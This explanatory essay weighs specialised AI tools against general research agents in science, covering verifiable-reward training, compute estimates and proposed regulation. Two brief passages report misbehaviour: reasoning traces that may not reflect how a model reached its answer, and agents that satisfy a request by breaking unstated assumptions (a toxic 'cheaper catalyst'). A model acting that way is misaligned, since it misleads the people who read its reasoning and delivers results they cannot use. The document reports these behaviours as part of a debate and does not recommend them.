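The model no longer has to match anything a person wrote. It could produce an explanation better than any in its training text, and people could prefer it. But because this training rewards the answers people prefer, it cannot reliably reward a correct proof over a wrong one if the people comparing them can't tell the difference.

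### Reward for being right

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual method. The model receives a question, writes out its reasoning and gives its final answer in a marked place. Software extracts that answer and compares it with the known one. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and training aims to maximise the average reward.

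A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and scores each attempt against the others:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Suppose two of the eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training software then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

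According to *CAPE* (2025), DeepSeek showed with R1 that rewards based on simple rules can bring out reasoning without any training on human preferences. The rewards depended on, for example, whether a mathematical answer was correct or what a compiler reported about a piece of code. But DeepSeek started from a base model that had already learned from human text.

The reward also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so the reward itself doesn't require the model to reason by human methods. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, or be complete enough for a checker to reach the same answer. People who read a model's reasoning as if a colleague had written it could therefore be misled.

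Researchers disagree about how far this training takes a model beyond its base. Much of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If a base model solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts, its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is over 99 per cent. Training that raises the success rate on a single attempt to 60 per cent hardly changes pass@256, because the base model could already find the answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study that found roughly this pattern. Standard training often improved the score on one attempt but left the score on many attempts unchanged or lowered it. The proposed explanation is that the model fails every attempt at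 problems just out of its reach, so they produce no reward to learn from. The paper's remedy is a curriculum that gives the model some outside help before training relies on the reward.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view, that reinforcement learning creates abilities the base model lacked. It argues that a model can improve at simple steps it already sometimes gets right, then chain them into solutions the base model would almost never produce. It cites experiments in which pass@k rose substantially after training on artificial puzzles such as Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Such puzzles make it easier to separate a new combination from a remembered one, but they are very different from research. Comparing models over many attempts also has a weakness, since a base model with hundreds of tries will sometimes reach the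 right answer by luck.

Whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities or draws out ones they already have was still an open question in October 2026, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Base models already show habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, and one study it cites found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use them. Another found that starting a base model's answer with a short cue, such as the word "Alright", recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. This implies that much of the ability was already in the base model.

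Given these findings, "human-imitating" accurately describes next-token training but only partly describes today's reasoning models. A reasoning model's language, its knowledge and many of its methods come from human text. Which of those methods it uses, and how long it persists with them, depends increasingly on what has led to right answers. For example, the disproof of the Erdős conjecture used published mathematics, but no person had written that proof for the model to copy.

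How much imitation remains also depends on the subject. The reward requires a known answer to every training question, which is easy to get in arithmetic and harder in medicine. *CAPE* reports that models largely agree on whether an answer is right in medicine, chemistry and economics when experts have written a reference answer. The method can then be used in those subjects, but an answer counts as right if it agrees with the expert's.

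### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model produces only text, but other software can act on that text. If a scientist asks for the warmest year in a set of weather records, the model might write a short program in a format that the surrounding software recognises as a command. The software runs the program and adds the result to the model's input. If the result is an error message, the model may write a corrected program. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit that the developers have set.

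The loop lets the network take many steps instead of one, and the available commands determine what it can affect. For example, a network with a command that controls a pipetting robot can carry out an experiment. The person who builds the loop also decides which commands need approval, and so largely determines how autonomous the agent is.

Developers can also train a model on the whole loop, such as by rewarding it when a finished program passes its tests. This moves it further from imitation, because error messages and test results show what works rather than what people tend to write. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that agents will run experiments, check the results and add them to a shared body of knowledge. Experiments provide rewards much more slowly than compilers do, so this kind of training will be easiest to extend to work that a computer can simulate.

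### Language models of proteins and genomes

Protein and genome language models apply the training methods of language models to sequences that nobody wrote, so a model trained with these methods does not necessarily imitate people.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. It learns to predict the next letter, using the same loss function that language models use to predict the next word. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, and the model can do better only by finding patterns in genomes. The ESM family of protein models learns by filling in hidden parts of a sequence, as BERT does with words. ESM3, the 2024 version, has 98 billion parameters and also takes proteins' structures and functions as input.

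These sequences carry information because of natural selection. A mutation that ruins an essential protein tends to kill the organism or leave it without offspring, so the broken version seldom reaches a database. A model that learns to predict which letters appear therefore learns indirectly which ones make a working protein. AlphaFold gets similar evidence from its alignment of related proteins, while a protein language model stores it in its parameters during training. Some structure predictors, such as ESMFold, are adapted from protein language models.

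Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that these models are called "language models" because they borrow their architecture from language models. Epoch, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, also calls some of them general-purpose because they learn from unlabelled sequences and scientists can adapt them to many tasks. That description is fair within biology, and these traits make them foundation models. But a biological model such as Evo 2 cannot discuss a paper or write a program. It is broad but still specialised, because it trained on one kind of scientific data.

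Science-tuned language models mix the two kinds of data. Galactica, which Meta released in 2022, learned mainly from text but also from protein and gene databases. Google made Minerva by giving PaLM further training on technical writing. Epoch calculated that a large general model trained on about ten trillion tokens could train on all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences then in public databases, and they would still make up a minority of its data.

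The training data determine what a next-token predictor imitates, and protein and genome models show that it need not be people. An objection to imitating humans therefore does not apply to the genome model Evo 2, though an objection to very large sequence models might.

### How much computation each model takes

Epoch's usual estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

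The factor of 6 arises because making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Evo 2, this gives 6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion, or 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

For models that don't fit this formula, Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* estimates the operations used in training by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved, typically 30 to 50 per cent. AlphaFold 2 trained for about 11 days on 64 chips (128 cores), with each chip capable of 123 trillion operations a second. At 30 per cent, that is about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The same calculation gives about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> for GraphCast, which trained for four weeks on 32 faster chips. The table uses these two results and Epoch's estimates for the general models.

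| Model | Parameters | Training data | Objective | Training compute (operations) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | About 93 million | Measured protein structures, related sequences and some of its own predictions | Place atoms where laboratories found them | About 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | A protein's structure |
| GraphCast (2022) | 36.7 million | 39 years of reanalysis | Predict the next states of the atmosphere | About 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Weather maps for ten days |
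| Evo 2 (2025) | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion letters of DNA | Predict the next letter | 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> | DNA sequences and their probabilities |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion tokens, mostly text and code | Predict the next token, then follow instructions and match preferences | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Text and code |
| Grok-3 (2025) | Not published | Not published | Predict the next token, then reinforcement learning | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Text and code |

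Training Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 10<sup>5</sup> times as much computation as training AlphaFold 2 or GraphCast, and about 10<sup>2</sup> times as much as training Evo 2. Grok-3 used the most computation of any model in Epoch AI's list of large models from about mid-2025. Its figure is an estimate based on the size of xAI's cluster and the company's statements. Epoch's margin for estimates of this quality is a factor of three either way, which would barely affect a ratio of 10<sup>5</sup>.

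The closed frontier models of 2026 have no published figure for training compute. Epoch had already declined to estimate it for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, because its method of inferring training compute from test scores doesn't work when a model also does a lot of computation while answering. Epoch projected that about 30 models would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the start of 2027, so Grok-3's scale is unlikely to remain unusual.

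The largest biological models are those built with the methods of language models. Epoch finds that the leading protein language models used about ten times as much computation as the leading AlphaFold-type models. Even so, Epoch searched for biology models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and found none.

The 10<sup>5</sup> ratio compares a model for one task with a model for thousands, so it does not measure the relative resources needed to solve any particular problem. It also leaves out the laboratory work that determined the protein structures used to train AlphaFold and the supercomputer time that produced the reanalysis data used to train GraphCast.

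## The case that specialised tools are enough

AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast each took a tiny fraction of the computation that goes into a large language model. Several critics of the leading AI companies conclude from models like these that people can get most of what they want from AI by building tools for particular jobs. They think the far more general systems the companies are pursuing would add too little to justify the danger or the cost. They disagree about what the main danger is, and even about whether such systems are close.

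### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, makes this argument most fully in the March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*, written in his own name. He divides AGI into autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the worst risks come from systems strong in all three, because they could replace people wholesale. He considers a system that lacks one of them, such as a driverless car, AlphaFold or a general model that only answers questions, easier to manage.

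Aguirre accepts some general models. His definition of "Tool AI" includes general-purpose AI at about the level of an average person, combined with narrow AI and guaranteed human control. He expects a great deal from capable general "oracles" that give answers but take no actions. He would also let developers combine many components into a system that is general and capable as a whole, as long as people can understand and control how the parts work together. One design he suggests would use half of a fixed amount of computing for general training and half to make the model superhuman at a few tasks.

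In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that stopping short of AGI would sacrifice surprisingly little. He thinks people have barely begun to use the models they already have, and he cites the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who believes that models the size of GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. He adds that many of the most capable systems are narrow and take little computation to train. He says AlphaFold's training took a 100,000th as much as GPT-4's. His own figure for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and AlphaFold 2 took roughly 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, so the fraction is probably closer to a 10,000th, but that still supports his point. Finally, he says that nuclear physics doesn't need an artificial nuclear physicist, because human ones already exist and would do more with better tools.

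This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that specialised tools can reach every result people want. Webb's remark is a forecast about the economy, and the point about physicists depends on experts having enough time. One of Aguirre's own footnotes also complicates the case for specialised tools. Driving looks like a narrow task, and fairly small systems do it fairly well, but he says that making it reliable enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world. Some scientific work may be similar. A chemist with a strange result might have to consider a contaminated reagent, a faulty sensor or a mislabelled sample, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance for a specialised model to learn.

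Aguirre accepts that his plan would delay cures, and calls this "a real cost". He also considers the possibility that some enormous benefit can come only from AGI. His answer is that people can wait until AGI is safe and collect the benefit then, whereas they can't undo a catastrophe. One can write the comparison as an inequality, with waiting the better choice if

Δp × V > d × b

Here Δp is how much the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe, V is the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, d is the length of the delay in years, and b is the benefit lost per year. If a ten-year delay lowered the probability by one percentage point, it would be worthwhile as long as b was less than a thousandth of V. But if nobody used the time to make AGI safer, Δp could be zero, and the delay would only lose benefits. Aguirre says almost everyone would still get the rewards in the end, but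 this leaves out the people who would die during the delay, and the benefits they would miss are a large part of b.

### Javorsky on cancer

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who also works at the Future of Life Institute, examines AI companies' best-known promise, to cure cancer, in her essay *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026). She asks whether each obstacle to a cure is caused by a lack of intelligence. If it isn't, she looks for the real cause. If it is, she asks whether existing AI can deal with it. Superintelligence is needed only for obstacles caused by a lack of intelligence that existing AI can't supply, and Javorsky thinks there are few of these.

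A lack of intelligence was holding back the prediction of protein structures, and a specialised model could supply it because biologists had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank. Reading mammograms is similar. But some trials have to follow patients for five or six years because the disease progresses slowly. Halicin, an antibiotic found with the help of AI and validated in 2020, still hasn't reached patients. Javorsky blames the market, because doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve and a company can't expect to earn much from one. American hospitals designed their electronic records around billing, so the data a model would need to learn how cancer develops often don't exist.

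Javorsky cites estimates that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, with no matching rise in drug approvals. She takes this as evidence that more intelligence wouldn't help. But the amount of published work is a poor measure of how much thinking goes into a problem. If papers appear faster than anyone can read them, that could be an argument for a machine that reads them all. She would reply that up to 70 per cent of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so a machine trained on the literature would learn its errors. This is a serious problem for existing models, though a system that reasoned better might be better at recognising weak studies.

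Javorsky's argument is also narrower than it may seem. It is mostly against waiting for superintelligence, and someone could accept all of it and still use a chatbot every day. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), she says the progress in medicine is coming from scientists who build bespoke models on carefully prepared data, not from ChatGPT. But she also wants funding for AI that searches existing drugs for new uses, helps to redesign clinical trials and suggests hypotheses that go against the consensus. Much of that work is reading and writing, which general language models already do.

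She makes an exception for physics and mathematics, because their basic rules are known, and she agrees that progress in them has gone along with more capable AI. The disproof of the Erdős conjecture is therefore consistent with her argument. With this exception, her argument covers biology and medicine, and can't by itself support the claim that specialised tools are enough for science in general.

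Javorsky also complains about funding, comparing the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The first figure is 1.3 per cent of the second. Money withheld from data centres might not go to cancer research, since Congress sets the Institute's budget. Her argument is stronger for biotech start-ups, which compete with AI companies for venture capital and whose share of it she says is at a 20-year low.

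*Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, published by the journalism site Transformer, makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. It argues that turning intelligence into discoveries takes instruments, institutions and real-world data, so even a very intelligent machine wouldn't cure cancer as quickly as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects. This leaves open whether such a machine would cure cancer sooner than people with specialised tools.

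### Jordan, Hao and Gebru

The statistician and computer scientist Michael I. Jordan made a related argument in 2018, before chatbots worked well. His *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* criticises the field's attachment to "human-imitative AI", by which he means the goal of building machines with human-like intelligence. (Training a model on human text is a different kind of imitation, although today's language models involve both.) He contrasts this goal with building tools that extend what people can do, such as search engines, and large systems that join data, machines and people, such as a transport network.

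Jordan argues that imitating human intelligence is neither sufficient nor necessary for building such systems. Good artificial drivers wouldn't be enough for a safe road system, which might have to work more like air traffic control, with vehicles and a network exchanging information. Imitation isn't necessary either, since chemical engineers learned to build factories without first building an artificial chemist to design them. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article* (2019), Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, agrees with what she takes to be his most important point, the need for a proper engineering discipline with systems that work as claimed.

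The factory example is good evidence that general-purpose language models are not strictly necessary for technical progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would speed that progress up, because the engineers had no artificial chemist in 1900 and might well have used one if they had.

The journalist Karen Hao is more concerned with the harm large models do to other people. In *Empire of AI* (2025) she describes the energy and water that data centres use, the low-paid workers who label disturbing material to make chatbots less offensive, and the power that large models give a few companies. She prefers small systems built for one task on carefully chosen data, such as AlphaFold and a speech recogniser for the Māori language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built the recogniser from about 300 hours of recordings that speakers had agreed to provide. The community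 kept control of the recordings, which it could hardly have done if they had been part of the training data for a general-purpose model.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that safety engineering begins with a statement of what a system is for and the conditions in which it should work. They say nobody can write that statement for a machine meant to do everything, so no set of tests could establish that it is safe. They want researchers to build "well-scoped" systems instead. WeatherNext fits this description, since anyone can compare its forecasts with the weather that follows. Aguirre makes a similar point about predictability, saying that a chess program may make moves nobody foresees but will still only play chess, whereas a general model can do kinds of things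 its makers didn't expect.

Others object mainly to autonomy. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argues in Newsday that science needs AI to check and strengthen people's work, rather than autonomous systems that need human checking. His objection would apply to a research agent, but asking a chatbot to look for mistakes in a draft is roughly what he recommends.

The reasons for this view can conflict. Aguirre thinks AGI could be only years away and fears that people will lose control of it, though he also worries about companies concentrating power. Gebru and Hao think the companies exaggerate what they are building, and that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from current harms to workers and communities. If Gebru and Hao are right, giving up AGI would mean losing little, because it wouldn't have delivered much. The loss could be much larger if AGI would be as powerful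 as Aguirre expects, and the case for giving it up would then have to rest on the danger. They would also judge some laws differently. A legal limit set just above today's largest training runs might address much of Aguirre's concern, but it would leave in place every existing data centre and most of what Hao objects to.

### The argument as premises

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows. Few of these authors rely on every step.

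1. Most of the scientific and technical benefits that people want depend on tasks that someone can specify and check. (Empirical.)
2. Specialised models, or general ones no more capable than those that already exist, can do these tasks well enough under human direction. (Empirical.)
3. Where they can't, the main obstacle is usually missing data, slow experiments, money or rules, and greater machine intelligence would not remove it. (Empirical.)
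4. Building more general and autonomous systems would add serious harms, such as loss of control, exploited labour or concentrated power. (Empirical, but partly a forecast about systems that don't yet exist.)
5. Avoiding those harms is worth the benefits that would come later or not at all. (A value judgement, which depends on the size of both.)
6. Governments can restrict the dangerous systems and leave the useful ones alone. (Empirical: a claim about technology and politics.)

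The conclusion is that people should build the tools and stop, or at least slow, the pursuit of AGI. Someone could accept the premises about science but reject this conclusion, for example because they think the harms are small. Someone else could accept the conclusion because of the harms alone, and think that avoiding them justifies losing the benefits. Aguirre's argument relies heavily on the claim that existing general models are good enough, which matters much less to Gebru, who would rather do without them.

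### Whether tools stay tools

The claim that governments can restrict one kind of system and spare the other met an objection well before ChatGPT. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that systems limited to giving information will lose out to systems that act. One reason is economic. A model that proposes experiments on Friday and waits until Monday for a chemist to approve them will fall behind one that runs them over the weekend. The other reason is that a system that can choose which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and which software to use will also become better at prediction, so even someone who only wants answers has a reason to prefer an agent.

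AI companies have since moved in the direction Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that developers are making AI more agent-like because customers want it. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intended.

The objection is weaker against a model such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has no actions to take. A forecaster who spends a few minutes reading WeatherNext's output also loses little of a five-day warning. The learning argument could still apply to weather, because a system that directed aircraft to the most informative part of a storm might produce better forecasts. But that system would still be specialised in weather. Competition may therefore make specialised tools more autonomous without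 making them much more general, and Aguirre has no great objection to a system that is autonomous and narrow.

People can easily turn a language model into an agent by adding a software loop, which is a problem for the general, passive systems that Aguirre wants to keep. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either would be less useful, since many scientists would want help planning experiments.

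A passive model may also lose less by lacking agency than Gwern suggests, if most of a language model's ability comes from predicting text.

### What the proposed laws would permit

Aguirre would expect this, since he thinks the market will produce AGI unless governments intervene. *Keep the Future Human* proposes limits of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training any model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for running one. Governments would enforce these limits through the few companies that make advanced chips. These companies could build in a meter that stops a chip after a certain amount of computation unless a regulator renews its permission.

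For systems below the limit, Aguirre would place the heaviest legal liability on developers of those that are strong in all three properties. These developers would be liable for any harm, without the victim having to prove fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid these stricter rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or that it used little computation.

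Aguirre also proposes a scale of licences based on how many of three properties a system is strong in. A system strong in one needs no permission for training, though it may need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before release. His examples are AlphaFold, for its intelligence, and GPT-4, for its generality. A system strong in two must be registered, independently audited and supported by a safety case. A system strong in all three needs approval before training starts. Aguirre doesn't treat narrowness as a guarantee of safety, and says an expert virology model should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

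Aguirre's claim that people would lose surprisingly little depends partly on keeping the best general models, but his definition of strong autonomy, read strictly, would put many of them in the most restricted class. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can "easily" make it carry out tasks with many steps. He didn't think GPT-4 met that definition, but a newer model that works well inside an agent's loop probably does, even if the developer sells it only as a chatbot.

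Limits on computation are easier to apply but go out of date. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, then after five years a developer could do with 10<sup>25</sup> operations what had once taken 10<sup>27</sup>. He accepts that regulators would have to lower the limit, and that it might eventually stop being useful. Lowering it would bring it closer to the amount of computation used to train the largest scientific models, though it could at first be lowered without reaching them. Epoch AI found no biology model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

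Draft agreements to halt superintelligence go further. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a plan that would put all frontier development under a single international body and replace his graduated rules with outright prohibitions. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, but people could keep using existing models. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast both fall below the monitored range. Evo 2, at 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>, is over the limit, although it was trained only on DNA. The treaty's governing body could grant exemptions in such cases, and the draft gives self-driving vehicles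 and medical technology as examples. It is uncertain whether a large genome model would get one, since it could also help someone design a pathogen.

The European Union's AI Act already distinguishes general-purpose models from specialised ones, but it sets duties for general-purpose models without banning them. Those duties don't apply to specialised models, though these can still face strict rules because of how people use them, for instance in a medical device. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Aguirre argues that the Act does little to prevent AGI, because it doesn't treat AGI as an unacceptable risk and has limited power over American companies.

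| Rule | AlphaFold 2 or GraphCast | General model that only answers questions | Expert-level research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's licences | Allowed, perhaps with a safety case | Allowed, with audits and a safety case once it reaches expert level | Needs approval before training and strong guarantees of control |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Allowed without monitoring | Existing models stay in use; new training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations banned | Same limit, whatever the autonomy |
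| EU AI Act | Outside the rules for general-purpose models | Allowed, with documentation, and with risk testing for the largest models | Allowed, with the same duties for the model inside it |

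## The case that science needs general systems

Aguirre's licences would put their tightest limits on expert-level research agents, which several prominent people in AI expect to do more for science than any other kind of system. These people argue that research involves many kinds of work and that specialised models can do only some of them, not that specialised models have failed.

### Weighing imperfect evidence

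Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, and Suhas Mahesh, a specialist in AI for materials discovery, made this argument in *AI for science needs reasoning, not just data* (Schmidt and Mahesh, 2026), published in MIT Technology Review. The essay responds to AlphaFold's developers, who called the system "the template for how AI can accelerate all of science to digital speed".

Schmidt and Mahesh think few other fields can follow that template. AlphaFold's developers had a public archive of measured structures that took 53 years to build, mainly with protein crystallography, which gives unusually repeatable results. Results vary more in most experimental work because cells change as laboratories keep growing them, chemicals contain traces of other substances, and humidity differs from day to day. Even a well-funded field could therefore collect a lot of data that is too inconsistent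 to train a network like AlphaFold. Schmidt and Mahesh make exceptions for weather forecasting, much of genomics and a few areas of chemistry.

Scientists still get results from imperfect evidence. A biologist looking for a new drug target might calculate how well a molecule fits into a protein, simulate how the two move, and run a few laboratory tests of whether they bind. If the simulation and the tests disagree, the biologist has to know how each method tends to go wrong. Schmidt and Mahesh think the real skill in science is weighing methods against one another in this way. They say agents can now do it, because a language model can run all these tools, compare the results and revise its conclusions without a large dataset for each new question.

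The argument is weakest in claiming that agents can already do this. Schmidt and Mahesh admit that agents still make things up, lack consistent judgement and can run on their own only for a limited time. They predict that these problems will go away but don't explain why. Inconsistent judgement is an especially serious problem because they want the agent to supply judgement. Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking* (2026) describes agents that help researchers get from a question about a disease to an experiment. But its author thinks no system can yet choose a question worth asking, design a new kind of experiment to answer it and judge how much the result matters.

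Schmidt and Mahesh expect speed to be the biggest gain. They imagine an agent that reads a thousand papers in an hour, designs 500 molecules and has learned from its failed tests by the next morning. That pace is realistic for tests that run on a computer, but cells may take days to grow. Stef van Grieken, who runs the protein-engineering company Cradle, says in R&D World's *Cradle's CEO on the AI agent boom* (2026) that an agent can find out in minutes whether a program works, but a new medicine has to get through a long series of slow steps.

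Schmidt and Mahesh also hope that agents will make research easier to repeat, because agents record everything they do. A log would help other researchers rerun an analysis, but it wouldn't show that the cells had changed, which is one reason Schmidt and Mahesh give for varying results.

### Amodei's virtual biologist

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes much further in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He defines "powerful AI" as a model, probably similar to today's language models, that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields. Such a model could work alone for days or weeks, use a computer as a person does, and direct robots or laboratory equipment. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This closely matches the combination of generality, autonomy and ability that Aguirre wants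 to prevent.

Many biologists doubt that AI can help much, because a program that analyses data can't produce more of it or make it cleaner. Amodei replies that they have the wrong kind of AI in mind. He wants a "virtual biologist" that could help create the missing data because it would do everything biologists do, including designing experiments, having robots or people carry them out, and inventing new ways to measure things.

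He doesn't think intelligence alone would be enough, and he lists five things that limit what it can achieve:

- The outside world is slow. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some data don't exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far more intelligent machine could predict them only slightly further ahead.
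- People and institutions impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can change.

Most of Javorsky's obstacles to curing cancer would fit on this list. She and Amodei disagree about how much a very intelligent machine could do about them. Amodei expects it to eventually find ways around many of them, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

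He thinks roughly one major discovery a year, often a new method such as CRISPR gene editing, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. He argues that these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, and that powerful AI could therefore deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

As evidence, he says the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes.

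This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Scientists who succeed once tend to get better jobs and more funding, which would also help them succeed again. The CRISPR delay suggests that people overlooked a connection, but it is only obvious in hindsight which of the many curiosities in bacteria deserved attention. Amodei also says that other scientists often take years to support promising work, and gives mRNA vaccines as an example. More intelligence might not have shortened that delay.

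The slowness of experiments also limits what kind of speed-up is possible. If thinking takes up a share s of a project, and AI does the thinking k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If thinking takes up half of a project's time and AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project still takes about half as long as before. For a tenfold speed-up, experiments would have to account for less than a tenth of the original time. Amodei's estimate is compatible with this limit because he thinks most of the major discoveries don't depend on one another, so machines could work on many at once. Ten times as many projects could produce ten times the discoveries even if none finished sooner. But they would need about ten times the laboratory capacity, unless the AI was much better than people at choosing experiments.

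In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI and writes that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90 per cent confident it would arrive within ten years, according to cpwalker's essay *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*.

### Kohli and Hassabis

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science team, stresses breadth in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), published in the journal Daedalus. Almost nobody is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, he says, but an AI system can draw on both and may find connections between them. He contrasts specialist models with agents, which he calls more general and capable of open-ended exploration. His main example is Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on Google's Gemini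 model that proposes hypotheses and experiments.

Kohli expects AI to move from helping with science towards doing some of it. But he describes today's systems as tools for scientists, and he expects people to oversee future ones. He reports a new difficulty with agents that generate hypotheses. Unless scientists specify a problem very precisely, the agent tends to find a solution that breaks an unstated assumption. For example, a chemist who asks for a cheaper catalyst might get one too toxic to use. A model like AlphaFold avoids much of this problem because its developers fixed the question in advance.

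Many of the successes in Kohli's essay came from specialised models, including AlphaFold and GNoME, which predicts which new materials will be stable. His case for generality is stronger in mathematics. In 2024 two specialised Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2025 a version of Gemini solved five. That Gemini model incorporated some findings from AlphaProof, so the specialised work contributed to its success.

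Hassabis is more cautious about what AI will do by itself. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he tells James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, that scientists should regard AI as a tool "for the next decade or so". He expects hypotheses to come from human experts, whom AI might make ten or a hundred times more efficient. He thinks asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that AI can't yet do it. As a test, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it produces general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

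This is hard to reconcile with Kohli's account, in which Co-Scientist already proposes hypotheses. Hassabis may mean only the most original hypotheses, since his examples are Einstein's theory and the great conjectures of mathematics. He may also have become more optimistic since the interview. In August 2026 he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand", as ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reports. He defines AGI as having every cognitive ability of the human mind, which would include coming up with new hypotheses.

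Hassabis also appears to disagree with Schmidt and Mahesh about how many problems suit the AlphaFold approach. He says that "a lot of problems" meet his criteria: a vast space of possible answers, a clear objective to measure them by, and either enough data or a simulator that can generate more. Schmidt and Mahesh say that the conditions are rare, but they are talking mainly about measured data, which a good simulator can sometimes replace. Both claims could be true, because many problems could qualify and still be a small share of science.

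### Google's move towards agents

Google has changed its priorities. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* cited a Financial Times report that the company had broken up the AlphaFold team and moved most of the original authors to other work over the previous year. Nearly a quarter of the full-time Google DeepMind authors had left the company. Kohli told the Financial Times that the strategy for nine years had been to focus each project on one concrete goal, and that it had "evolved". Google DeepMind now also builds systems based on Gemini to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

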